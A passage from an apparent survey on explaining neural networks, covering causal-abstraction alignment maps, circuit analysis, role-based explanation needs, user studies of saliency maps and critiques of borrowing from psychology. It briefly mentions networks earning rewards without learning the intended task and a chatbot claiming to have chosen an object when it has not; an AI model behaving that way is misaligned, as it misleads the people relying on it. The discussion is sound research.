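This reply to the worry about location depends heavily on the *alignment map*, the rule that translates activations into the causal model's variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues that exact agreement between a model and a network under matching interventions need not determine where in the network each variable is.

### When almost any algorithm fits

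Researchers could also try more complicated maps than rotations of the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that with no restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs it. The most important of the proof's five assumptions are that every layer retains enough information to identify the input, and that for any output, each layer has some pattern of activations that produces it.

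A network that has memorised its sums and never computes X + Y illustrates roughly why this is true. Each input still produces its own pattern of activations, so a complicated enough map can pair the pattern for (1, 2, 3) with the value S₁ = 3, even though the network never computed that value. When researchers change S₁ to 9, the map can supply a pattern that happens to make the network answer 12, so the network passes the test although the addition took place in the map.

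Philosophers have discussed a similar problem about computers. John Searle argued in 1990 that, on a loose enough definition of computing, the wall behind him was running a word processor.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed that the problem arises in practice. They gave language models sentences like "Ana and Ben were in a bar. Ben gave a mango to", where the right answer is "Ana". The algorithm they tested uses the order of the names to choose between them. With a flexible map, it reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights. The algorithm could also be fitted to trained models too small to have learned the task. On a different task, one algorithm stayed at around 50 per cent even with a flexible map, probably because the map was not powerful enough.

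The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, because the proof does not apply to them. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues studied, the linear map's accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map was almost perfect from the start. This suggests that the linear map was the better guide, though the researchers say they cannot formally justify this intuition. A linear map could also miss information that some small networks store non-linearly.

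Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps are allowed, and they think the choice of maps should depend on what the explanation is for. They also hold that for part of a system to represent something, the part must carry information about it, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent it. The codebook seems to fail the second condition, because the network never used X + Y. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly, so allowing only linear maps may not exclude much.

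Testing a map on unfamiliar inputs also helps. When Sutter and colleagues used names that had not appeared in the maps' training, accuracy fell sharply, as we would expect if the maps were lookup tables for the training names. The maps still worked on new sentences with familiar names, so a test that used only such sentences would have missed the problem.

More recently, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that even linear maps can mislead. In one example, a network correctly chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular. Suppose it makes this choice from a number n, which is negative for "is" and positive for "are". Another number, g, is −1 if the subject is a man and +1 if the subject is a woman, but has no effect on the verb. For "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter", n might be −0.5 both times, while g would be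 −1 for the man and +1 for the woman.

Now suppose the map treats g + n as a single variable, with a value of −1.5 for the man and 0.5 for the woman. Replacing the man's value with the woman's moves the activations diagonally, adding 1 to both g and n, so n becomes 0.5 and the network writes "are". The subject's gender then appears to control the verb. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, distributed alignment search with linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations found false features of this kind.

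In this example, the network's ordinary behaviour shows the mistake. If a female subject led to "are", the network would write "the woman next to the counter are", and it doesn't. Budding and Zednik's requirement that a model fit behaviour as well as internal structure would catch this mistake, but not a false model that also predicted the ordinary answers correctly.

### Explaining how a model recalls a fact

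Vilas and colleagues think that finding a part that affects the output is only the first step in an explanation. They think an explanation should connect four levels, one more than Marr's three, and use the recall of facts as their example.

- **Problem.** A fact consists of a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris). The system receives (France, capital, ?) and has to supply the missing attribute. This level also covers why the system has the ability, for instance because chatbot users expect true answers.
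- **Algorithm.** The system raises the scores of words associated with the subject, with the relation and with the two together. It then combines the scores and chooses the highest.
- **Primitive operations.** The step that raises the scores could use a key-value memory, a collection of paired patterns. When the input matches a pair's key, the memory outputs its value, which contains the associated information.
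- **Implementation.** In a language model, these memories could be in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, or in the attention layers.

In an example with invented scores, "France" might add 3 points each to "Paris" and "wine", and "capital" 2 points each to "Paris" and "Berlin". The two words together add 1 more point to "Paris", which wins with 6 points against 3 for "wine" and 2 for "Berlin".

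Findings at one level can guide the search at another. Neuroscientists had long known which brain areas were involved in understanding speech, but they learned much more about what each area does after proposing a sequence of computational steps for the process. Evidence at a lower level can also rule out a hypothesis at a higher one. For example, if a network's design cannot carry out a function, researchers should not describe the network as computing it.

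Vilas and colleagues also ask for *severe tests*, which a proposed mechanism would probably fail if it were wrong. For factual recall, they predict that some keys in a feed-forward layer will respond strongly to the subject's tokens, and that the paired values will raise the scores of the subject's attributes. An untrained network should not show the same pattern. The flexible alignment maps fail this kind of test because they found the algorithm even in networks with random weights.

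A good account should also explain failures. A model may get a fact wrong because it never learned that fact, or because the question's wording did not bring it out, and these failures presumably have different causes inside the network. The mechanism should hold for literature as well as geography, and for the questions that real users ask. Vilas and colleagues offer their account as an illustration based on other people's findings, and did not run these tests.

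### Combining several kinds of evidence

Kästner and Crook think that explainable AI relies too much on "divide and conquer", in which researchers develop a separate method for each kind of question and user. They would keep LIME and similar techniques, but doubt that many separate answers will add up to an understanding of the whole system. They recommend the kind of coordinated research that biologists use to discover mechanisms. Researchers would break an ability into sub-functions, find the parts responsible for each, and put the parts back together to check that they produce the ability.

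Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A highlighting method could identify the label as the cause without explaining why a written word has this effect. Researchers who examined the network found units that responded both to pictures of things and to their written names, which made the mistake easy to understand. Kästner and Crook say ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed the problem. A tester would have found it by chance if they had tried labelling fruit, but knowing about the units gives testers a reason to try this.

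Their main example is InceptionV1, an image classifier in which Olah and his colleagues studied curve detection. The researchers used feature visualisation to sort the units in the first five layers into families, then followed the connections backwards from the units that seemed to detect curves. Early units detected simple stripes, later ones combined the stripes into lines, and even later ones combined the lines into curves. The curve units also responded to curves in natural photographs. Tests on artificial images with different colours and fillings helped rule out that the units recognised only particular curved objects.

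The researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand, following their description of the algorithm, and its responses to curves were very similar to InceptionV1's. This is strong evidence that the algorithm can produce the behaviour, and the earlier tracing makes it likely that InceptionV1 uses it. Their description summarises more than 50,000 parameters in a few sentences, but it explains only one of the many things that InceptionV1 detects.

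### Larger networks and more complicated behaviour

Budding and Zednik are unsure whether causal abstraction will work for large AI systems. The ways of adding three numbers are easy to list, but there may be far too many possible models of how a network predicts the next word. They hope that tools-to-theories will narrow the choice, as it has in cognitive science. Vilas and colleagues cite work suggesting that searching large networks for explanations at the level of very small parts may take an impractical amount of computing.

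Kästner and Crook reply that nobody has to examine every parameter, because the same patterns often recur within a network and a fairly abstract description may be enough. They also expect findings to transfer between systems, because developers increasingly use similar designs and there may be only a few efficient ways to do a difficult task.

There is some evidence that the method works on larger networks. In 2023, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others used distributed alignment search on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, as it judged whether a price lay within a given range. They found that the model used two true-or-false variables, one for each end of the range. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama, a language model from Meta, uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about concepts that repeat in a cycle, such as the months of the year. The small network that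 Nanda and colleagues studied used angles for similar arithmetic, so findings may not transfer between systems as readily as Kästner and Crook hope.

These studies involve large networks but simple tasks. A causal model of checking a price needs only two variables, but one of how a chatbot writes an essay might need thousands, and researchers would have to propose them all before testing them.

Kästner and Crook accept that coordinated research takes a lot of time, money and skill, and that it may only be worthwhile where mistakes would be serious. They see an advantage in the delay, because governments and the public would have more time to respond if regulators required some mechanistic explanation before companies could use AI in high-stakes settings. Outside researchers would also need access to a network's activations to carry out interchange interventions, and many companies do not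 release the weights of their most capable models.

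## Judging an explanation by who needs it

Most people who deal with a credit-scoring system could not use a causal model of its units, even a perfectly accurate one. A rejected applicant wants to know what counted against her, and a bank teller may only need to know what to type in each box. Zednik therefore judges an explanation by whether it gives the person receiving it the knowledge their role requires. Other researchers borrow from the psychology of explanation, which studies what people want when they ask "why?" and what they conclude from the answer.

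### Six roles around one loan

Zednik's main example is a program that learns from a bank's past customers. It finds how details such as income, age and address correlate with loan repayment, then uses those correlations to estimate the risk of lending to someone new. He takes a list of six roles from Richard Tomsett and others and matches each to Marr's questions, which he sums up as *what* a system does, *why*, *how* and *where* in the hardware.

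| Role | Person in the loan example | Main question | Something they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Teller who enters the details | What | The date of birth goes in as year, month, day |
| Executor | Back-office employee who decides on the loan | Why | An output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk |
| Decision-subject | Applicant | Why | A low income counted against the application |
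| Data-subject | Past customer whose records trained the system | Why | Which personal details the system draws on |
| Examiner | Regulator or auditor | Why | Whether the system treats a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk |
| Creator | Developer or engineer | How and where | Which internal variables to change, and which hardware holds them |

Creators have to look inside the system because they may have to change it. Zednik supposes that the program combines its inputs into abstract categories, one of which roughly corresponds to "foolhardy". The program might put an applicant who once lost money in a Ponzi scheme in this category, although a bank employee would see nothing unusual about them. To correct this, a developer would need to know that the category exists and how it affects the estimate.

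The matches between people and questions are only approximate. A past customer may ask where the system stores her data, because privacy laws differ between countries. Zednik's "why" also covers different needs. The executor needs to know what a number means, while the applicant wants a reason for a decision, and an explanation could easily provide one without the other.

### Tanks, weather and looking outwards

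Zednik illustrates the difference between "what" and "why" with a well-known, probably apocryphal story. A neural network learned to tell photographs of friendly tanks from photographs of enemy ones. But the photographers had taken all the friendly tanks in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. An accurate description of what the network did is that it labelled these photographs correctly. But an officer deciding whether to fire needs to know why it gave those labels, because on a cloudy day it would presumably label a friendly tank as an enemy.

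The answer to the officer's question is a fact about the photographs. Zednik concludes that people who ask "why" often need to look at the environment in which a system learned and now works, rather than inside the system. For the same reason, he thinks a loan applicant should learn which facts about her mattered, but has no similar claim to know how the program represents and calculates with them. He argues that she owns her personal data, while the company owns the program's data structures.

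This is a good account of what the answer should contain, but someone still has to find the answer. The two sets of photographs might also have differed in their backgrounds or camera angles, and the photographs alone would not reveal which difference the network used. Zednik expects that a heatmap, which highlights the most influential parts of an image, would pick out the clouds. He describes making one by working backwards from the network's output through its activations and weights to calculate how much each unit contributed. The officer can ignore the network's internals only because someone else's software has analysed them. A behavioural experiment could avoid that analysis by testing the network on friendly tanks under cloud.

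Zednik also acknowledges that a heatmap can be used to answer a "why" question only if the highlighted parts look like something a person recognises. Networks often rely on patterns that people have no name for, and what a person recognises depends on what they already know. Zednik accepts that two people in the same role may need different explanations, but leaves those differences aside.

### Why this and not that

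Psychologists have studied such differences, along with habits that most people share. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation and complained that most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

His first finding is that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened *instead of something else*. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, give the example of Mr Jones, who opened a window because he was hot. That explanation is a poor answer for someone wondering why he didn't turn on the air conditioning, since the heat was a reason to do either. It is also a poor answer if they are wondering why Ms Smith, who was sitting closer, didn't open the window herself.

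Miller illustrates how this applies to AI with an imaginary program that classifies pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. If a user asks why the program labeled a picture a spider and not a beetle, the explanation can be that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. The number of legs doesn't explain why it labeled a picture a beetle and not a fly. In Miller's simplified scheme, both have six legs and two wings, so the explanation would have to be that beetles have two eyes and flies have five.

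A contrast makes explaining easier, because the explainer only needs to find a relevant difference and can leave out every cause the two cases share. But people often don't say which contrast they have in mind. A rejected borrower may wonder why the bank didn't accept her, or why it rejected her and accepted her neighbour. Her large debts might explain why she was rejected, but not why her neighbour was treated differently if he owes just as much.

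Miller also found that people expect one or two causes, not a complete list. Most adults, for example, can explain to a child why a bouncing ball stops without tracing the whole chain of causes behind it. People tend to choose causes that are unusual, close in time to the event or under somebody's control.

A third finding is that people prefer causes to statistics, but the two can overlap when a system learned from statistics. In Miller's imaginary dialogue, the user asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs, and it replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". That statistic is also the cause of the program's behaviour. A borrower might similarly learn that most past customers with her income failed to repay. This would explain the program's estimate without giving any reason to think that she would fail to repay.

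Finally, people explain things in conversation. They try to say only what is relevant and what the listener doesn't already know, and the listener can ask further questions. In 2017, Miller and his colleagues found little use of research on human explanation in explainable AI. Of 17 relevant papers on a workshop's reading list, one based its method on such research, and four evaluated their methods with data on human behaviour. The sample was small, but the workshop's own community had chosen the papers.

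### Feeling that one understands

Asking people whether they understand an explanation is an unreliable way to test it, because people often overestimate their understanding. In a 2002 study, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, locks and helicopters. Most people gave themselves fairly high ratings, but they lowered them after trying to write out how each device worked, step by step. They lowered them again after trying to answer a question such as how to pick the lock. This overconfidence, called the *illusion of explanatory depth*, affects people's understanding of how things work much more than their knowledge of facts or procedures.

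AI systems can produce the same illusion. Greta Warren and colleagues tested explanations for a program that predicted whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. Some participants read causal explanations, such as "John was over the limit because he drank many units". Others read *counterfactual* explanations, which describe how a different input would have changed the result, such as "John would have been under the limit if he had drunk fewer units". Participants found the counterfactual explanations more satisfying and trusted the program more after reading them, but both kinds improved participants' predictions of the program's decisions by about the same amount.

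Counterfactual explanations may still have a practical advantage. Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne found that these explanations did more to align people's own decisions about whether to drive with the program's recommendations. This is an improvement only if the recommendations are right.

Many researchers therefore measure understanding by asking people to predict what a system will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions of this test. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the output for a slightly different input. Studies with people are expensive, so some researchers use language models instead, but according to the same paper, these models can make their predictions without relying on the explanations.

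### Predicting what people will infer from a saliency map

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, tried to calculate in advance what people would conclude from a saliency map, another name for a heatmap of an image. According to their theory, people first assume an AI system will classify a picture as they would. They then compare the system's map with the map they would have drawn themselves for each possible label. The more similar the two maps are, the more likely that label seems.

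Yang and colleagues expressed this with Bayes' rule:

P(label | map) ∝ P(map | label) × P(label)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(label) is the probability people give the label before they see the map. P(map | label) is proportional to e^(−λ(1 − s)). Here s is the similarity between the system's map and the human one, from 0 to 1, and λ controls how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps become less alike.

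In one trial, the two possible labels were "toaster" and "quill". Suppose, with invented numbers, that people initially give "toaster" a probability of 0.7 and "quill" 0.3, and that the system's map has a similarity of 0.8 to the map people would draw for a quill and 0.3 to the one they would draw for a toaster. If λ is 4, the map is e², or about 7.4, times as likely under "quill" as under "toaster". The weights are then 0.3 × 7.4, or about 2.2, for "quill" and 0.7 × 1, or 0.7, for "toaster", so the probability of "quill" rises to 0.76.

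The researchers tested the theory with 89 photographs, 59 of which the image classifier ResNet-50 had misclassified. Participants chose which of two labels the classifier had given each picture. One of the two was always the correct label for the picture. A control group of 41 people saw only the pictures, and their answers supplied P(label). Another 46 people also saw saliency maps. A separate group marked the regions they thought mattered for each label, which supplied the human maps.

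Without saliency maps, people chose the correct label in 73 per cent of trials. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that people project their own judgements onto the system, but participants may simply have expected an AI system to be accurate.

The maps improved people's predictions by about 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong and worsened them by about 3 points when it was right. On 33 of the 89 pictures, people did worse with the map than without it. The average gain was 8 points, partly because the classifier was wrong on an unusually large share of the pictures. If the same effects held for a classifier that was right nine times out of ten, the maps would reduce people's overall accuracy by about 1.3 points (0.1 × 14 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.3). The maps might still be worth having, since noticing the mistakes often matters most.

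The theory predicted fairly well which pictures people would find easy. The correlation between people's predicted and actual accuracy was 0.86, where 1 would mean that the theory ranked the pictures perfectly. However, the theory used the control group's answers to the same pictures, so some of this agreement would have occurred even if the maps had no effect. Comparing the full theory with a version that ignored the maps is a better test, and the full theory had a smaller error, even on pictures that the researchers had left out when setting λ. Using the theory more widely would be laborious, because people have to mark the important regions of every picture first.

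### What people add to an incomplete explanation

A saliency map highlights a region of the input but doesn't show how the system interpreted it. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that people fill such gaps with assumptions, using the everyday concepts they use to explain one another's behaviour.

They illustrate these concepts with a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. Debris on its camera made the software read a 20 km/h speed sign as 50 km/h. The car was travelling at 50 when it hit an unseen bump and left the road. A full explanation has four parts:

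- how the system represented the situation, here as a road with a limit of 50;
- what caused that representation, here the sign and the debris;
- any outside cause that did not affect the representation, here the bump;
- a contrast, such as what the car would have done with a clean camera.

Jacovi and colleagues examined four common types of explanation and found that each left out at least one part. Suppose a program rates the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive and highlights the word "Mexican". One reader might think the program was responding to a nationality and expect it to treat "Indian" similarly. Another might think it was responding to a type of food and expect the same for "fish". The highlight is compatible with both interpretations, so at least one of the readers may predict the program's behavior incorrectly.

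This analysis involved no experiments, but a more recent user study fits it well. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people wiggly lines that a supposed AI system had sorted into two classes. Each line contained a peak if it belonged to class A or a valley if it belonged to class B, hidden among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap highlighted part of the line. The researchers had programmed the classes, so they knew the correct explanation and could make the heatmap wrong by a chosen amount. They avoided photographs because people can often guess a system's output by recognising the object.

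Each participant practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the system's answer for 20 more without it. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Overlap between the highlighted region and the right one | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Heatmaps with an overlap of 70 per cent or less were of little use. The difference in results between 85 and 100 per cent overlap was too uncertain to show whether small errors matter. Even with perfect heatmaps, some people did little better than guessing, while others predicted very well. The heatmaps highlighted the relevant parts of the line, but people had to work out the pattern themselves. When Baer and colleagues asked the 51 people in this group what pattern the system used, only 14 named the peaks and valleys. Another 31 named something else, and six described no pattern in the line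 at all.

Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their own accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. This makes ratings hard to rely on, because users of a real system usually can't tell whether its explanations are correct. The task was artificial, though. A doctor reading a heart trace would know much more about which features might matter than these participants knew about unlabelled lines.

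Predicting a system's output is also different from making a good decision with its help. Baer and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on decisions as mixed. In some studies, explanations made people follow an AI system's advice more often, whether the advice was right or wrong. In others, explanations made people less likely to follow bad advice.

### When a satisfying explanation is false

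If people's reactions are the test of an explanation, a false one might pass. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg themselves report that people judge an explanation more by whether it is useful and relevant than by whether the cited cause is true. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo found that people prefer simple explanations to likely ones more than they should. A bank could use these findings to write explanations that sound right to rejected applicants and conceal the real reasons.

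False explanations can also do harm even when no one intends to deceive. Katelyn Morrison and colleagues asked people to identify birds with an AI system's help and found that incorrect explanations made them less accurate, especially if they were not experts. In a similar study of architectural styles, people who had received incorrect explanations also did worse when they later worked without the system.

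Miller does not deny that truth matters, but his findings are more useful for choosing which true causes to mention, since even a perfectly accurate explanation has to leave most of them out. For example, a program could truthfully mention either a spider's eight legs or its lack of wings. On this view, researchers should first check that an explanation fits the system and then test whether people learn from it. Baer and colleagues' results are a good reason to do both, because a correct heatmap still left most people with the wrong idea.

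Jacovi and colleagues give a more radical reply. They doubt that any readable explanation of a complex system can be completely accurate, so they call an explanation successful if it gives a person a *coherent* picture of the system, one that further observations do not contradict. Accuracy helps but is not strictly necessary. If the system does something unexpected, the person can ask more questions and revise the picture. A false explanation should therefore fail eventually if people keep testing it.

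Some people can test an explanation much more thoroughly than others. An officer who only ever saw friendly tanks in sunshine and enemy tanks under cloud could keep believing that the network recognised tanks, because nothing he saw would contradict that belief. A loan applicant usually sees a single decision, while an examiner can run thousands of invented applicants through the program, changing only their place of birth, and is much more likely to discover that the stated reason is wrong.

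## The case against borrowing from cognitive science

Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, computational cognitive scientists at Radboud University, think that combining psychology with AI could easily combine the worst of both fields. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they argue that psychology brings weak theories, a neglect of formal methods and a habit of testing for effects, and that AI researchers tend to mistake their products for theories of the mind, or even for minds.

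An effect is a difference in behaviour between conditions. For example, people are slower to name the ink colour of the word "red" when the ink is blue than when it is red. Psychologists have confirmed this effect many times since 1935 and still disagree about its cause. A researcher who finds a famous human effect in a chatbot may therefore have only found another behaviour to explain. Ku and colleagues report that reasoning in words makes models worse at recognising faces, which is useful to know but doesn't explain how the models recognise faces.

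Some of psychology's effects may not be real. In 2015, a large collaboration repeated 100 published studies. Ninety-seven per cent of the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36 per cent of the repeats did.

In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Guest illustrates the problem on the AI side with tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before anyone knew what caused them. A system that predicts what people will do may likewise explain nothing about why they do it. Surrogate models have the same limitation when researchers use them to explain an AI system.

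Van Rooij makes a stronger claim, that no amount of training will bring AI systems close to human-level cognition. The claim comes from a 2024 proof by her, Guest and others that finding a human-like system by learning from data would take an impractical amount of computing. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objected that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The rest of van Rooij and Guest's case doesn't depend on this claim, and a bank's customers would need explanations of its software no matter how little it resembled a mind. Van Rooij and Guest are mainly warning psychologists not to replace human participants or their own theorising with AI. Their warning applies to explainable AI when researchers treat a system's resemblance to people as an explanation.

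### Good predictions from the wrong features

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers often make this mistake about vision. Many researchers call deep networks the best models of human vision because the networks predict people's errors and brain activity better than other models do. The public ranking Brain-Score combines such results. One of its tests uses recordings from two macaques shown thousands of pictures of objects in different sizes, positions and orientations. Brain-Score averages over these differences, so you can't tell from a high score which features of the pictures produced the good predictions.

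Bowers and colleagues use an example from Guest and a co-author, in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock although the two work in completely different ways. Networks can be just as misleading. When researchers added to each photograph a single pixel that indicated its category, networks learned to use the pixel instead of the object, even when people could barely see the pixel.

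Marin Dujmović and colleagues then asked whether a network that relied on such a clue could still look similar to a brain. They used *representational similarity analysis*, which has three steps:

1. Show the same images to both systems.
2. Within each system, measure how much the responses to each pair of images differ.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of differences.

Suppose a monkey's responses to a cat and a dog differ by 2, to a cat and a car by 8, and to a dog and a car by 9. Researchers could mark each category's pictures with a small patch of pixels, placing the cat and dog patches 10 pixels apart, the cat and car patches 40 apart, and the dog and car patches 45 apart. If a network's activations reflected only these positions, its differences would be proportional to the monkey's, giving a correlation of 1. Dujmović's team found that, for some placements, networks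 trained on pictures with patches matched the monkeys' brain activity about as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did.

Comparing errors has its own difficulties. If a person and a network each classify 80 per cent of pictures correctly, then by chance alone they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent of them. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

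κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agree on 84 per cent of pictures, κ is 0.16 ÷ 0.32, or 0.5. Geirhos and others found values close to zero for a range of networks, including one with a very high Brain-Score for behaviour. Networks trained on much larger collections scored higher, but the ten top-ranked networks reached only 0.17 on pictures reduced to their edges.

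Like Vilas and colleagues, Bowers and colleagues want researchers to run severe tests, which a false model would probably fail. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, whose work they draw on, describes one in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026). People and neural networks learned to classify objects by how their parts were arranged, and seemed to do equally well. The researchers then kept the parts but changed the arrangement, for instance by moving the top part to the bottom. People changed their answers, but the networks did not.

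In a comment on Mayo's post, Bowers applies the same criticism to Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million decisions from psychology experiments. Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. But Bowers and colleagues found that it could often recall 256 digits in a memory test on which people manage about seven. Bowers says a journal editor rejected this criticism on the grounds that Centaur is not a theory and need not match people in extreme situations. He replies that limited short-term memory is hardly an extreme situation. His point is strong if Centaur is supposed to model the human mind, but matters less if researchers only use it to predict the results of familiar kinds of experiment.

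Bowers and colleagues criticise the use of networks to explain people, but their argument also applies to using psychology to explain networks. If similar scores are not enough to show that a network sees as people do, they are not enough to justify applying a psychologist's explanation of human vision to the network.

Some later evidence is more favourable to the networks. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* (2024) reports the kind of controlled experiment that Bowers and colleagues asked for. Increasing both the contrast and the variability of a stimulus can make people more confident without making them more accurate, and it did the same to the networks. However, this similarity may come from the stimulus rather than from a mechanism that people and networks share. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*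 (2026) found that newer networks matched people's patterns of answers better than older ones did. Bowers and colleagues' 2022 verdict on particular networks is therefore partly out of date, but their objection to relying on correlations still holds.

### Four differences between AI systems and people

AI systems have no body and no evolutionary history. Bowers and colleagues argue that several pressures shaped human vision at different times in evolution, so it probably did not evolve only to classify objects. People also need to infer an object's three-dimensional shape from a flat image on the retina, though many different objects could produce the same image. The brain seems to do this with rules of thumb, such as grouping nearby lines together. A network trained only to label photographs may never need these rules, so explanations that rely on them may not transfer. The lack of an evolutionary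 history does help researchers such as McCoy and colleagues, who explain a network from its written objective.

Language models also learn from human writing, which includes psychological tests and discussions of their results, so a model may have learned the wrong answers people usually give as well as the right ones. A typical human mistake is evidence about how a person thinks, but it is weaker evidence about how a model processes the question, because the model might be imitating the mistake.

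A third difference is that one language model can write as many different speakers. It can continue a text by a physicist, a frightened child or a liar, so a personality test may measure the character suggested by the prompt. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues illustrated this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A chatbot may say it has chosen an object when it hasn't. If the user asks for the answer several times from the same point in the conversation, the chatbot may name different objects, all consistent with its earlier replies. Developers reduce this problem by training chatbots to adopt one fairly steady character, but a test result still describes the model as prompted in that test.

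Finally, Donders timed people's responses because he couldn't observe the stages of their thinking. Researchers with access to a network can read all its activations, so similar methods may seem needless. This objection is convincing for features that engineers designed, such as MSDNet's five stopping points, but less convincing for anything the network learned in training, which no design document describes. Vilas and colleagues accept that networks are more accessible than brains, but say that researchers who study networks face many of the same problems as neuroscientists, including choosing which parts to study.

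### Mental words and what they imply

Many technical terms in AI come from everyday talk about minds. Attention heads, for example, copy information between tokens, and nothing in their design requires them to notice anything. In 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticised colleagues who gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and then seeing whether the programmer could convince anyone that it understood something.

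*Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) traces criticism of anthropomorphism back to Francis Bacon, who warned against treating human senses as the measure of things. In practice, describing an AI system with a mental word can imply more than the evidence supports. If someone believes that a passage is in French, we expect them to say so and to continue it in French. When Anthropic's researchers changed the language represented in Claude's J-space, the model called a Spanish passage French but continued it in Spanish. Saying that Claude "believed" the passage was French would lead a reader to predict the wrong continuation.

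Comparing AI systems to humans can also limit what engineers try. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) questions the assumption that human-like methods work best for machines. One of its examples is splitting text into bytes, the units in which computers store it, instead of into words that people recognise.

Banning mental words would also remove a sometimes convenient way to predict behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to treat a chess program as wanting to protect its queen if this helps a player predict its moves. Researchers can keep a mental word and state what using it commits them to. Geiger, Harding and Icard do this for "represent" by requiring that the system use the information and be capable of misrepresenting it. Sceptics can then test whether a system meets each requirement.

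### A similar task does not require a similar mind

Budding and Zednik expected the objection that AI systems are unlike people. They say there is no need to assume a close resemblance, because the two fields share the task of explaining complicated systems that learn from and adapt to changing environments.

This description is broad enough to apply to an economy, and it fits a chatbot less well once the chatbot's weights are fixed. The better defence is that some borrowed methods have worked without any assumption that networks resemble people. Bojarski and colleagues moved parts of the road image to find out which ones affected PilotNet's steering, and the result would be just as informative if no human driver used the same cues. Researchers need the resemblance only when they borrow psychology's conclusions, for example by assuming that an error has the same cause in a model as in a person.

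### When the human standard is the bias

Others reply that sceptics can be biased too. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) gives the name *anthropofabulation* to the mistake of judging other animals or machines against an exaggerated idea of human ability. Critics often say that deep networks need too much data, are easily fooled, can't be interpreted, and find ways to earn rewards without learning the intended task. Buckner argues that people share many of these faults. For example, human decisions are also opaque, and students who memorise past exam papers can earn good marks without learning the subject.

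Buckner's reply about data is less convincing. AlphaGo played more than 100 million games of Go against versions of itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner argues that people learn from more examples than common sense suggests. This reduces the difference, but 2,000 to 1 is a large gap to close. He doesn't claim to have shown that networks think like people, and he leaves open whether they can tell causes from correlations.

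Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, distinguish two opposite errors. *Anthropomorphic bias* is attributing human qualities to a model without justification. *Anthropocentric bias* is judging a model by human standards without justifying them, and refusing to accept that it might have a real ability that differs from ours. They think researchers often guard against the first and neglect the second.

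One form of anthropocentric bias is assuming that a model lacks an ability whenever it fails a test, even if something else caused the failure. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better. The cause can also be inside the network. The small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on clock arithmetic had already developed a general method while memorised answers were still interfering with its performance on new sums.

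The other form, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is dismissing a model's method because it differs from the human one. People don't add numbers by combining angles, but this method can work for sums that weren't in the network's training data. Millière and Rathkopf would therefore count it as real competence, unlike looking up answers in a table of memorised sums.

This defence could excuse any failure, since there might always be some interfering factor that nobody has found. To use it fairly, researchers have to name the factor and test whether removing it improves performance, as Lampinen did. The defence also doesn't help Centaur, because recalling 256 digits is a good reason to doubt a system offered as a model of human memory, even though it is no reason to deny that the system can remember digits.

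### What both sides accept

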